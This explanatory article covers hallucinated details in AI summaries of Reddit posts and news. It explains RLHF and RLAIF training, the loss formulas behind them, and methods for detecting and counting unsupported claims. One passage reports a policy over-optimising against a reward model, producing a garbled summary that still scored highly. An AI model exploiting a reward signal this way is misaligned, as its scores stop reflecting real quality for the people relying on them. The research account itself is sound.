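# Hallucination in summarisation: invented details, and whether AI-labelled training reduces them

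## What is a hallucination in a summary, and how is a summariser trained on feedback?

An automatic summariser is a computer program that writes a short version of a text. Modern summarisers are language models, which write new sentences instead of copying them from the text. They sometimes include plausible statements that the text does not support, which researchers call hallucinations. Developers often improve a summariser by training it on judgements about which of two summaries is better. These judgements can come from people or from another AI model, and the choice may affect how often the trained summariser hallucinates.

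*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a hallucination in a summary. The researchers, at Google, trained two small language models to summarise Reddit posts, one on people's preferences and the other on the preferences of a larger language model. One post came from somebody with anxiety who feared a heart problem and whose parents would not let them use the family's medical insurance. Both models included this, but the model trained on human preferences added "I'm 20 years old" and a plea for help. According to the paper, the post neither mentions nor implies an age. The researchers noticed a few such cases while comparing the two models' outputs and left a systematic check to later work.

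### Unsupported, false and merely inferred

The source is the text that the model summarises. A hallucination is any statement in the summary that the source does not support, and a summary's faithfulness is how fully the source supports it. The standard definition comes from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), in which annotators marked every stretch of a summary that the source did not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the source did not count as hallucinations.

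An added detail is a hallucination that the source never mentions, like the age of 20. A contradiction is a hallucination that conflicts with the source, for instance by swapping two people's names. Researchers call added details extrinsic and contradictions intrinsic, though the terms don't match exactly, because Maynez and colleagues sorted errors by where the wrong material came from. Their running example is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system described Sadiq Khan, a Labour politician in the article, as a former mayor. This error is intrinsic because the system misused names and roles that the article contains. Another system wrote "Nigel Goldsmith", which they class as extrinsic because no Nigel appears in the article, even though the name also conflicts with the correct one.

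Newer papers have changed the meanings of the two words again. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses "extrinsic" only for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data, and "intrinsic" for output that contradicts the input or lacks support in it. The invented age would be intrinsic under these definitions.

A summary can be unfaithful to its source even if every statement in it is true. Suppose someone posts, "My landlord has kept my deposit for two months and ignores my emails. Is it worth going to court over £600?" and a model summarises it as "I live in Leeds and my landlord has kept my deposit for two months. Should I sue?" Even if the writer does live in Leeds, the summary is unfaithful because nothing in the post supports that detail. The model guessed correctly, but the same habit would produce the wrong city on the next post, and someone who has only the summary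 cannot tell a correct guess from a wrong one.

In *HALOGEN*, a test of language models, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) count any fact in a summary that the source does not entail as a hallucination, even if the fact is correct. Question answering often uses the opposite rule. For example, *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) instructs the judge not to count extra correct details as hallucinations when they are missing from the reference answer. That rule makes sense when the reference is one good answer among many, but not for a summary, where the summariser has only the source to go on. Comparing hallucination rates across benchmarks therefore partly compares their definitions, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out.

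It is harder to say whether an inferred detail is a hallucination. If a summary of the invented post read "My landlord owes me £600", most people would accept it, although the post never states the size of the deposit outright. Lee and colleagues give a real example, in which a teenager had angered his mother by buying a computer for 5000 kroner and a monitor from somewhere else for about 2000. The AI-trained model wrote that he "bought a used gaming-PC for 7000kr". The post arguably supports that figure, since the two prices add up to it, but the summary wrongly includes the monitor in the price of the computer. The human-trained model kept the two prices apart but wrote that purchases over 2000 kroner required the mother's permission, when in the post she objects to them being made without telling her.

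In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) try to define these distinctions using logic. Let D be the source, s a sentence of the summary, and E knowledge of the world outside the source.

- If D implies s, the sentence is supported, whether or not the source spells it out.
- If D implies that s is false, the sentence is contradicting.
- If D implies neither, and D together with E still does not imply s, the sentence is fabricated.
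- If D alone does not imply s but D together with E does, the sentence is "Out-Dependent".

Their example of the last class comes from a golf article which reports that Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986. A summary turned this into six wins at the Masters Tournament. Readers who don't follow golf would have to look up that the jacket goes to the winner of the Masters. Averaged over models, about 9% of the sentences in their collection of model-written summaries were of this kind, so how they are counted can change a hallucination rate considerably.

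Details that the source alone does not support are hallucinations under the plain definition, but researchers disagree about how much that matters. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of annotated summaries, has a "benign" category for hallucinations that world knowledge or common sense supports and that a reader would accept or welcome. Maynez and colleagues themselves accepted background knowledge if it was correct and improved the summary, and noted that the field had no consensus. For doctors' notes, *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) goes further. It treats "likely PUD" (peptic ulcer disease) as supported when a patient has described burning stomach pain and taking antacids, on the grounds that medical expertise consists of such inference.

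The dispute matters less for Reddit posts about the writer's own life. No encyclopaedia gives the age of an anonymous poster, so an invented age is a hallucination whether or not outside knowledge is allowed. The OpenAI team behind the main dataset also used a strict rubric for rating these summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). It scores accuracy from 1 to 7, and a summary containing anything the post does not mention, however small, can score at most 5.

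### The Reddit TL;DR dataset

"TL;DR" stands for "too long; didn't read". Reddit users put it in front of a short summary at the end of a long post, so millions of posts include a summary by the person who wrote them. These serve as reference summaries, the human-written examples a model learns from.

Stiennon and colleagues started from a collection of about 3 million such posts. They removed duplicates, posts longer than 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), posts on certain topics such as suicide, and posts from outside a list of forums that the general public could understand. They kept only posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, so that length would have less influence on judgements of quality. That left 123,169 posts, of which they held back about 5% for validation. The subject matter is narrow. Roughly two thirds of the posts ask about relationships, and over half come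 from one forum, r/relationships.

Each entry in a separate dataset of human preferences consists of a post, two candidate summaries and a person's choice between them. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 of these comparisons. Lee and colleagues, who took the posts and preferences for their experiments from OpenAI, give the size of the preference set as 92,000.

### Training on human preferences

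The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a language model already trained to predict the next token in a large body of text.

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT).** Developers first train the model to imitate the reference summaries, which the posters wrote themselves. Let π(y | x) be the probability that a model gives to summary y given post x. Fine-tuning adjusts the model to make the reference summaries as probable as possible, token by token, and the resulting model is called π_SFT. Stiennon and colleagues point out that this objective does not distinguish a serious error, such as making up a fact, from a trivial one, such as picking a different synonym. The later steps add a judgement of quality.

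For each post, the developers collect the reference summary and summaries from several models, then show them in pairs to labellers, who choose the better summary in each pair. In the OpenAI project, labellers wrote down what they took each summary to mean before seeing the post, which brought out ambiguities, and then marked their preference on a nine-point confidence scale. Their instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. An invented detail makes a summary less accurate, but accuracy is only third on the list, so a labeller could reasonably prefer a summary that contained one if it captured the post better. The labels are also noisy. On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

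**The reward model.** People are too slow to judge every summary that a model writes during training, so the developers train a second model to predict their choices. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned summariser with an extra layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), the score of summary y for post x. For each labelled pair, write y_w for the summary the labeller preferred (w for "winner") and y_l for the one the labeller rejected (l for "loser"). The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible on average over all pairs, is

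−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here log is the natural logarithm and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1. The formula assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers one summary to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability of the labeller's choice is σ(0) = 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred summary scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training strongly pushes its score up relative to the other summary's.

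This loss has no term for whether the source supports a statement. The reward model learns whatever distinguishes chosen summaries from rejected ones, so it learns to penalise invented details only to the extent that labellers noticed them and marked them down.

**Reinforcement learning.** The model being trained, called the policy, starts as a copy of π_SFT. It writes a summary of a post, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring summaries more likely. Stiennon and colleagues repeated this for a million summaries. This step needs no reference summaries, so they could use a larger pool of 287,790 posts. The reward model gives each finished summary a single score, so a false age in an otherwise excellent summary is only one influence on it, and the policy gets no signal about which sentence was wrong.

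The full reward R also contains a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) )

π_RL is the policy as it currently stands, and β is a number that sets how heavily the penalty weighs. The fraction compares how probable the summary is under the policy with how probable it was under the fine-tuned model. When the two agree, the logarithm is zero and costs nothing. Averaged over the policy's own summaries, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The penalty keeps the policy from settling on one narrow way of writing, and it keeps the summaries close to the kind on which the reward model learned to give sensible scores.

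The KL penalty still leaves the policy plenty of room to move away from the fine-tuned model. Stiennon and colleagues set β to 0.05, and their larger final policy had a KL divergence of 14. A typical summary was therefore about a million times more probable under the policy than under the fine-tuned model, or a factor of about 1.4 per token over forty-odd tokens. The penalty reduced the reward by 0.05 × 14 = 0.7 points.

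OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a plain-language account of the same project, gives an example of over-optimisation. In the source post, a 28-year-old who wants to take up gymnastics wonders if it is too late. The over-optimised summary is a garbled rant about a "28yo dude" who keeps putting off the hobby for logistical reasons, to the detriment of his fitness and academic progress. The post never mentions logistics or studies. The reward model scored such text highly because its training data contained nothing like it.

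Lee and colleagues followed the same sequence but used a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm and weighted the score by 1 − β, again with β set to 0.05.

### Replacing the human labeller

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model provides the preference labels. Bai and colleagues introduced the idea in 2022, using a mixture of human and AI preferences. Lee and colleagues used only AI preferences so that they could compare RLAIF with training on human preferences, and found that human raters liked the summaries from both methods about equally well.

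Their labeller was PaLM 2 Large, a general-purpose Google model, and the policy was the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small. The labeller receives instructions, the post and the two summaries, numbered 1 and 2. By default, it first writes an explanation of which summary is better, considering coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The prompt then ends with "Preferred Summary=", and the researchers take the probabilities the model gives to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescale them to add up to 1.

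The order of the summaries affected which one the model preferred. When the researchers swapped them and asked again, PaLM 2 Large chose the same position, and therefore the other summary, in 18% of cases, and the Extra-Small model did so in 56%. The researchers therefore ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. If a summary gets 0.7 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, its label is 0.6 and the other summary's is 0.4.

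A human label in this dataset is all or nothing, whereas the AI label carries a degree of confidence, and the reward model's loss changes to match. Let p be the labeller's probability for the first summary, y_1, and let d = r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2) be the difference in scores. The loss becomes

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

With p = 1, the loss is the same as the earlier formula. With p = 0.6, the loss is smallest when σ(d) = 0.6, so the reward model learns a small gap between the two summaries instead of a large one. The reinforcement learning step does not change.

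The AI labeller's instructions are based heavily on OpenAI's rubric for human labellers. They describe an accurate summary as one that does not say things that are not in the post, mix up people or mislead. Accuracy is one of four criteria, which the labeller weighs together to form a single preference, much as a person would. It does not check each statement in the summary against the source.

Two other methods need no separate reward model. One is direct RLAIF, also from Lee and colleagues, in which a language model rates each new summary from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. The reward is the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one and rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The labeller therefore rates the policy's current summaries, whereas an ordinary reward model was trained only on summaries written before the policy changed.

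*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which also drops reinforcement learning and trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected summaries, whether people or a model labelled them. The DPO loss is the reward-model loss above with β log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) in place of r(x, y). Here π_θ is the policy, π_ref is normally the fine-tuned model, and β again controls drift from π_ref. Training raises the probability of the preferred summary relative to the rejected one.

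## How are unsupported details detected and counted?

To compare two ways of training a summariser, researchers have to find and count the unsupported details in hundreds or thousands of summaries. People or other models can do this, but both make mistakes. When invented details are rare, a detector's false alarms can outnumber the invented details it correctly identifies.

### Human annotation

The most informative method is to have people mark spans, the exact words in a summary that the source does not support. *FaithBench* used 11 annotators, most of them experts on hallucination. When an annotator selected words in the summary, a browser tool highlighted the source sentences closest in meaning. The annotator then labelled the span, wrote down a reason and, where possible, linked the span to the matching part of the source.

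Checking summaries by hand is slow, and experts still miss unsupported details. At least two annotators read each summary separately, then discussed it. Before discussion, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. Afterwards it reached 0.75 for clear cases, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Annotators who agree that a detail is invented may still mark different words. In the summary from Lee and colleagues, the model added "I'm 20 years old". If a human annotator marks "20 years old" and a detector marks only "20", a score that requires identical boundaries gives the detector zero. A common alternative is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged text that is wrong) and recall (the share of wrong text that is flagged) into one number between 0 and 1. Measured in characters, the detector has perfect precision but flags only 2 of the 12 annotated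 characters, so its F1 is 0.29. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, propose a third score that gives full marks to any prediction inside the annotated span, so the detector would get 1. In one of their examples, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00 depending on whether the annotation marks characters, words, names or whole sentences. A detector's score on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how it would do on another.

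Rating scales are quicker. A rater gives each summary a single mark for accuracy, as on the 1-to-7 scale that Stiennon and colleagues used. In SummEval, a widely used dataset of news summaries, three experts and five crowd workers rated each summary's consistency with its source from 1 to 5. Researchers often need a yes-or-no label instead. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual conversion, which labels a summary faithful if all three experts gave it a 5 and a hallucination otherwise. The ratings do not show which words are wrong.

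Raters may also label a summary by its overall impression. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) compared people's labels for whole summaries with sentence-by-sentence judgements from five language models. On two of four benchmarks, the human labels were closer to the average of the sentence judgements than to the worst one, for all five models. Results on the other two were mixed. If people do average, a whole-summary label is a poor way to find one false age among several true statements.

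### Entailment models and question answering

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. To check a summary, researchers use the source as the premise and each sentence of the summary as a hypothesis. A result of "neither" corresponds to an added detail, such as the invented age, and "contradicts" corresponds to an error, such as a swapped name.

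The first researchers to try this on summaries, in 2019, found that models trained on the standard entailment datasets transferred poorly, according to *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026). One reason is that those datasets pair single sentences, whereas a source can run to hundreds of words. A later system, SummaC, therefore compares each sentence of the summary with each sentence of the source and combines the scores. This can fail when a summary sentence draws on several source sentences. If a post gives the price of a computer in one sentence and of a monitor in another, neither sentence alone implies the total.

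More recent detectors do the same task but are trained on data collected or written for the purpose. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes several. AlignScore, which has 355 million parameters, was trained on 4.7 million examples from seven tasks, while MiniCheck was trained on 35,000 examples that a larger language model helped to write. Such detectors are small enough to run on every summary in an experiment with little computing power.

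Another method, used by the systems QAGS and FEQA, is question answering. One model generates questions about the summary, such as "How old is the writer?" A second model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source. For the invented age, the summary gives the answer "20" but the post gives none, and this mismatch shows that the detail is unsupported. The method fails if no question is about the age, or if the comparison treats "20" and "twenty" as different answers.

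### Checking claim by claim

Language models can now detect and count unsupported details by following written instructions. In the simplest version, the model checks the whole summary against the source for anything unsupported. In the more careful version, it splits the summary into single claims and checks each one.

*Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023) is an early example from Elicit, a company that makes software for searching and summarising research papers. The researchers had a language model list a summary's claims, then asked GPT-4 for the probability that the source supported each one. They multiplied these probabilities to estimate how likely the whole summary was to be correct, and flagged summaries that scored too low. On HaluEval, a benchmark that supplies one faithful and one hallucinated summary for each document, the system classified 76.2% correctly, where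 guessing would give 50%. Checking claims separately helped the weaker model more. ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 61.2% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 71.2%, while GPT-4's rose by less than a point.

*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to 41,331 summaries of news articles. GPT-5.5 first rewrites each summary as a list of sentences that make sense on their own, replacing "he" or "the policy" with whatever it refers to and adding nothing. It then checks each sentence against the article and labels it supported, contradicted or unverifiable. Sentences that contain only information about the article itself, such as its author, get a separate label and are not counted. Xia and colleagues keep complete sentences whole, so one invented word makes its entire sentence unverifiable.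 Ravichander and colleagues divide the text further, asking GPT-3.5 to break each summary into independent facts.

Splitting the summary with the invented age into single claims, in paraphrase, gives the following.

| Claim | What the post contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The writer has anxiety | The writer describes it | Supported |
| The writer fears a heart problem | The writer describes it | Supported |
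| The writer's parents will not let them use the family's medical insurance | The writer describes it | Supported |
| The writer is 20 years old | No age, stated or implied | Unverifiable |

One claim in four is unsupported, so the summary has a hallucination rate of 25%. The unsupported claim counts as "unverifiable" because the writer might well be 20. If the post had said the writer was 17, the claim would count as "contradicted".

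The model also added a plea for help to the summary. A plea is not a statement of fact, so one system might leave it out. Another might rewrite it as "The writer is asking for help" and check whether the post implies that. If it doesn't, the rate becomes two in five, or 40%. The same summary can therefore get different scores even if everyone agrees about the age.

With George and Stuhlmüller's method, the judge might give the three true claims probabilities of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.95, and the age 0.03. The product is 0.027, so the system flags the summary. But multiplying the probabilities also penalises long summaries, even accurate ones. If the judge is slightly unsure about each of ten true claims and gives them 0.95 each, the product is only 0.60.

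Claim-by-claim judges do fairly well when researchers check them by hand. Ravichander and colleagues agreed with their verifier on 91% of 100 claims from summaries. In the news audit, GPT-5.5's labels matched human labels for 94% of 880 sentences, while two people who independently labelled a subset agreed on 87%. However, raw agreement overstates a judge's skill when most sentences are supported. About 83% of the audit's sentences were, so a judge that called every sentence supported would be right about that often.

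*Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) compares a model that checked facts in meeting summaries with two human annotators, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. The annotators' kappa with each other was about 0.8. On faithfulness, the model's kappa with them was lower, at 0.62 and 0.57.

Splitting claims into smaller ones before checking them also seems to matter less than it did in 2023. When Si and colleagues did this, GPT-4o's average score rose from 76.1 to 76.6 and GPT-5.2's fell from 86.1 to 85.9. Splitting is now mainly useful for showing where the error is.

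### Added details and contradictions

Ravichander and colleagues manually classified the errors in 100 statements that their verifier had flagged in news summaries written by the more capable of their 14 models. In 83%, the model had misread or distorted something in the article, most often by getting a person, thing or action wrong. The other 17% added a detail from outside the article, and 11 of those 17 statements came from one small model, OLMo 7B. Of a further 50 errors from OLMo alone, 46% were added details, often about times or dates.

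The researchers used a different scheme for text simplification, in which a model rewrites a passage in easier language. They classified errors by how the model had changed the facts. An insertion adds new information, a substitution replaces one fact with another, and a deletion leaves the remaining text unsupported, for example by removing "may" from "may cause". Of 100 hallucinated statements in simplified texts, 49% contained an insertion, 49% a substitution and 7% a deletion. These total more than 100% because a statement can contain more than one type of error. Nearly all the insertions (94%) were severe, meaning that they introduced a new idea.

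Added details were the minority of summary errors, in a split of 83 to 17, so it would be wrong to combine the two sets of figures and conclude that they make up half.

Xia and colleagues' audit seems to show the opposite, with about six unverifiable sentences for every contradicted one. Much of the gap probably arises because the two studies categorise errors differently. When a summary exaggerates what an article says, Ravichander and colleagues would class it as a misreading of the source, but the same sentence may count as unverifiable in the browser audit, because the article does not rule out the stronger version. When Xia and colleagues read 90 summaries themselves, they found that entirely made-up content was rare and that the main problems were loose wording and supplementary background. The count of "unverifiable" sentences therefore includes more than invented details such as ages.

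### How good are the detectors?

Detectors' measured performance varies greatly with how hard the summaries are to judge. To make *FaithBench* deliberately hard, its creators, mostly from the software company Vectara, took summaries by ten models from eight families, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. They ran five popular detectors on the summaries and kept source passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten. After they removed unsuitable passages, 660 summaries of 66 passages remained. A later version has 750 summaries of 75 passages.

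Annotators could label a span benign (unsupported but true or sensible), questionable (a matter of opinion) or unwanted, and each summary took the worst label of any span in it. The researchers scored detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of hallucinated summaries a detector flags and the percentage of acceptable ones it passes. A detector that flags everything or nothing scores 50%. The best of 12 detectors, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 58%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 45%. The test passages were chosen because detectors disagreed about them, and some of the tested detectors had helped choose them. The scores therefore reflect performance on difficult cases and would be lower than the same detectors' scores on ordinary summaries.

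Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, found a way to do much better on the same material. Their system, FaithJudge, gives a language model the article, the summary to check, and the nine other summaries of that article with all the human annotations. The judge can thus see which mistakes models tend to make with this particular text. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy reached 84%. The same model without the examples managed at most 69%. (Tamber and colleagues left out the benign and questionable summaries for both figures, which makes the task somewhat easier than in the original *FaithBench* test.)

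FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations (81%) and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 faithful ones (13%). It also ranked the ten models much as the human annotations did, putting six of the 45 pairs of models in the wrong order. Vectara's existing leaderboard, which used its own small detector, put 16 in the wrong order. However, people must first annotate several summaries of every article, so FaithJudge suits a fixed test set better than a fresh collection of Reddit posts.

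Detectors have improved since, though unevenly. FaithLens, an 8-billion-parameter detector that Si and colleagues trained, averaged 86.4 out of 100 on a version of F1 across 12 datasets, slightly ahead of GPT-5.2 at 86.1. Checking 1,200 examples cost 10 cents with FaithLens and about 15 dollars with GPT-5.2.

Detection methods still struggle with hard cases. In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) tested seven methods on 6,461 examples from six tasks. On the *FaithBench* summaries, GPT-5-mini with reasoning switched on did best, with an F1 of only 0.39 for marking the right words and 0.49 for picking out the right sentences. GPT-5-mini is a small model by 2026 standards, so stronger ones may do better.

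Huang and Lane also found that trained detectors often fail on unfamiliar material. One scored 0.84 on test summaries from RAGTruth, the dataset it was trained on, but 0.32 on *FaithBench*. Hallucinated words are rare in the RAGTruth summaries, and the detector still flagged few words where errors were common. A detector trained on news articles may therefore be unreliable for comparing summaries of Reddit posts.

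Some of the detectors' apparent mistakes are mistakes in the human labels. GPT-5-mini completely missed 2,524 of the 10,066 spans that people had marked in the SHAM-Bench data. When Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 sort these misses, it attributed 64% to faulty human labels, although nobody checked its sorting by hand. Atasoy and colleagues asked two adjudicators to settle disagreements between the original labels and two language models. When both models contradicted a SummEval label, the adjudicators sided with the models 87% of the time, though the models' explanations, which they read before deciding, may have swayed them. Even so, the published scores probably understate how good the best detectors are.

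### When most summaries are good

A detector can be accurate and still give a misleading hallucination rate, because faithful summaries usually far outnumber unfaithful ones. Suppose 5% of a model's summaries contain a hallucination, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 summaries:

- 50 are bad, and the detector flags 40 of them.
- 950 are good, and the detector flags 95 of them.

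The detector flags 135 summaries, so it reports a rate of 13.5% when the true rate is 5%. Only 40 of the 135 flags, or about 30%, are correct. FaithJudge's error rates on hard summaries are close to this detector's.

*HalluPeer* (2026) tested detectors on 1,161 genuine reviews of scientific papers. Experts had found hallucinations in 20 of them. One trained detector caught all 20 but flagged 272 reviews, so only 7% of its flags were right. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the rest, which is three or four reviews. When hallucinations are this rare, a low false-alarm rate matters more than catching the last few.

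False alarms also make differences between models look smaller. If a second model hallucinates in 10% of its summaries, twice as often as the first, the same detector flags 8% of its summaries correctly and 9% wrongly. The total is 17%, compared with 13.5% for the first model. An 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference would require about 430 summaries from each model with a perfect detector, but about 1,650 with this one.

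If the detector's error rates are known, a standard correction recovers the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives it as

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where θ is the true rate, p the reported rate, q₁ the share of bad summaries that the detector catches and q₀ the share of good ones that it passes. In the example, (0.135 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.035 / 0.7 = 0.05, which is correct.

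The correction works only if q₀ and q₁ are accurate for the summaries being measured. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a study of rule-breaking posts on online platforms, points out that error rates from a convenient test set may not hold for the material researchers want to measure. Error rates from *FaithBench*, for instance, would be far too high for ordinary summaries.

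A comparison is distorted more seriously if the detector's error rates differ between the two models. Suppose it wrongly flags 10% of the first model's good summaries and 14% of the second's, perhaps because the second paraphrases more freely. If the second model hallucinates in only 2% of summaries, the detector reports 15.3%, against 13.5% for the first. The better model then looks worse, and a larger sample would only make the wrong result look more certain. Tamber and colleagues found such a difference in FaithJudge, which undercounted hallucinations particularly for models in the Command-R, Mistral and Qwen families.

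George and Stuhlmüller inspected about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts and agreed with 66% of its flags, so they multiplied every model's reported count by two thirds. But the share of flags that are right depends on how common errors are. For a model with fewer hallucinations, a larger share of the flags will be false alarms, so multiplying by two thirds will overstate its count.

A researcher who suspects that training has made invented details rarer therefore needs people to check a sample of each model's summaries, including some that the detector passed. The researcher can then estimate the error rates for each model separately.

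### Counts, shares and preferences

Even with perfect detection, different ways of scoring errors can rank the same two models differently. Suppose two models each summarise 100 posts. Model A writes three-claim summaries, ten of which contain one invented detail each. Model B writes eight-claim summaries, four of which contain five invented details each.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
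|---|---|---|---|
| Share of summaries with a hallucination | 10% | 4% | B |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.10 | 0.20 | A |
| Share of claims that are hallucinated | 3.3% | 2.5% | B |

The share of summaries with any unsupported details suits a reader who wants to know how likely a given summary is to be wrong, but it counts a summary with one false age the same as one that is mostly fiction. The number of unsupported details per summary distinguishes the two, but a few very bad summaries can dominate it. Ravichander and colleagues compute the share of unsupported claims in each summary and average those shares, so long and short summaries count equally.

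A model's ranking also depends on what counts as an error. In *FaithBench*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of ten models when only unwanted hallucinations counted. It dropped to joint seventh when questionable and benign ones were included, because it often added background that was true but not in the source.

Pairwise preferences produce a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins, rather than a count of invented details. Raters might prefer Model B for covering more of the post, or Model A for being brief, and invented details they don't notice have no effect on the result. A win rate is also relative, so two models that each win half the time might both hallucinate in 1% of their summaries or both in 40%. Asking raters only which summary is more faithful removes the influence of coverage and style, but the answer is still relative.

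Length affects all of these measures. Suppose every claim a model writes has an independent 2% chance of being unsupported. Summaries with three claims would average 0.06 hallucinations each, and 5.9% of them would contain at least one. With ten claims, the figures would be 0.20 and 18.3%. The share of unsupported claims stays at 2% in both cases, but padding a summary with supported claims lowers it. If the summary with the invented age had four more true sentences copied from the post, its share would fall from 25% to 12.5% with the false age still in place.

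People may prefer longer summaries because they have room for more of the post, so a model could become more popular and less faithful simply by writing more. Tamber and colleagues note that a model that copies out the whole article avoids hallucination without summarising anything. *TrueBrief* (2026) found that faithfulness fell as summaries got longer. It scores models on the average of faithfulness and completeness so that a model is not rewarded for saying very little.

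Longer summaries also give a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 1% of true claims, it will flag about 3% of faithful summaries with three claims and nearly 10% of those with ten. A model that writes ten-claim summaries would then appear to hallucinate about three times as often as one that writes three-claim summaries, even if neither had invented anything.

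## Where do the invented details come from before any feedback training?

Summarisers invent details even without preference training. Maynez and colleagues tested four models trained only to imitate reference summaries of news articles, and the models hallucinated in 73% to 79% of their summaries, depending on the model.

Researchers have found evidence for three causes of invented details. Reference summaries often contain facts that their sources lack. During pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, models also pick up expectations about people. Fine-tuning a model on facts it didn't learn in pretraining can also teach it to guess.

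### Reference summaries that say more than the source

People who post on Reddit may mention their age, city or job only in the TL;DR. Suppose a post complains about a boyfriend who won't share the bills and never gives the writer's age, but the TL;DR begins "I'm 24 and my boyfriend won't pay his half". The writer knows their own age, but a model in supervised fine-tuning is given only the post and is still trained to make that TL;DR, including the age, as probable as possible.

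The arithmetic favours guessing. Take all the posts that don't state an age, and let q be the share whose TL;DR states one anyway. If the model gives probability p to stating an age, its average loss on that choice is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p = q. If q is 10%, a model that states an age 10% of the time has a loss of 0.33, while a model that does so 0.1% of the time has a loss of 0.69. The more faithful model gets the worse score. The same applies to the number itself, where training favours the ages that posters most often give.

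How often the guesses appear also depends on how the model picks its words. In their final evaluations, Stiennon and colleagues had their models always choose the most probable next token. A model with a 10% chance of stating an age would then rarely state one, but it could still do so when summarising the kinds of post whose TL;DRs usually include an age.

The best measurements of how much reference summaries add to their source texts come from news. Maynez and colleagues used XSum, a dataset of 226,711 BBC articles. Each article's reference summary is the sentence the journalist wrote to introduce it, and the rest of the article often doesn't repeat the facts in that sentence. For example, an article about Zac Goldsmith never gives the year of the mayoral election, but its reference summary says 2016.

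The researchers picked 500 articles at random and collected five summaries of each, one by the journalist and four by models. Three trained annotators marked the unsupported words in every summary. The table counts a summary only if all three marked at least one of the same words.

| Author of the summaries | Added material from outside the article | Misused material from the article | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
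| BBC journalists | 73.1% | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| PtGen | 63.3% | 19.9% | 75.3% |
| TConvS2S | 71.5% | 17.7% | 78.5% |
| TranS2S | 68.1% | 19.1% | 79.3% |
| BertS2S | 64.1% | 16.9% | 73.1% |

The journalists added outside material slightly more often than any of the models, so imitation could explain most of the models' added details. Imitation explains less well why every model misused the article's own material at least twice as often as the journalists did. Maynez and colleagues attribute those errors to the models' poor understanding of the whole document.

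The journalists also knew what they were adding. The models learned to add the same kind of detail without having that knowledge, and more than 90% of their additions were false. The researchers had annotators check only the models' hallucinations, using Wikipedia and Google, and assumed that the reference summaries were true. BertS2S, which started from a pretrained model, produced the most true additions. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2022) later found that much of what the best summarisers of the time hallucinated was true, perhaps because those models had absorbed more knowledge in pretraining.

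All four models learned from the same references, so Maynez and colleagues' figures cannot show the effect of using different ones. The human annotations in *FEQA* (2020) allow a rough comparison. Added details were more common in models trained on XSum, and contradictions were more common in models trained on CNN/Daily Mail, another news dataset. But the CNN/Daily Mail models also copied much more of the articles' wording, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

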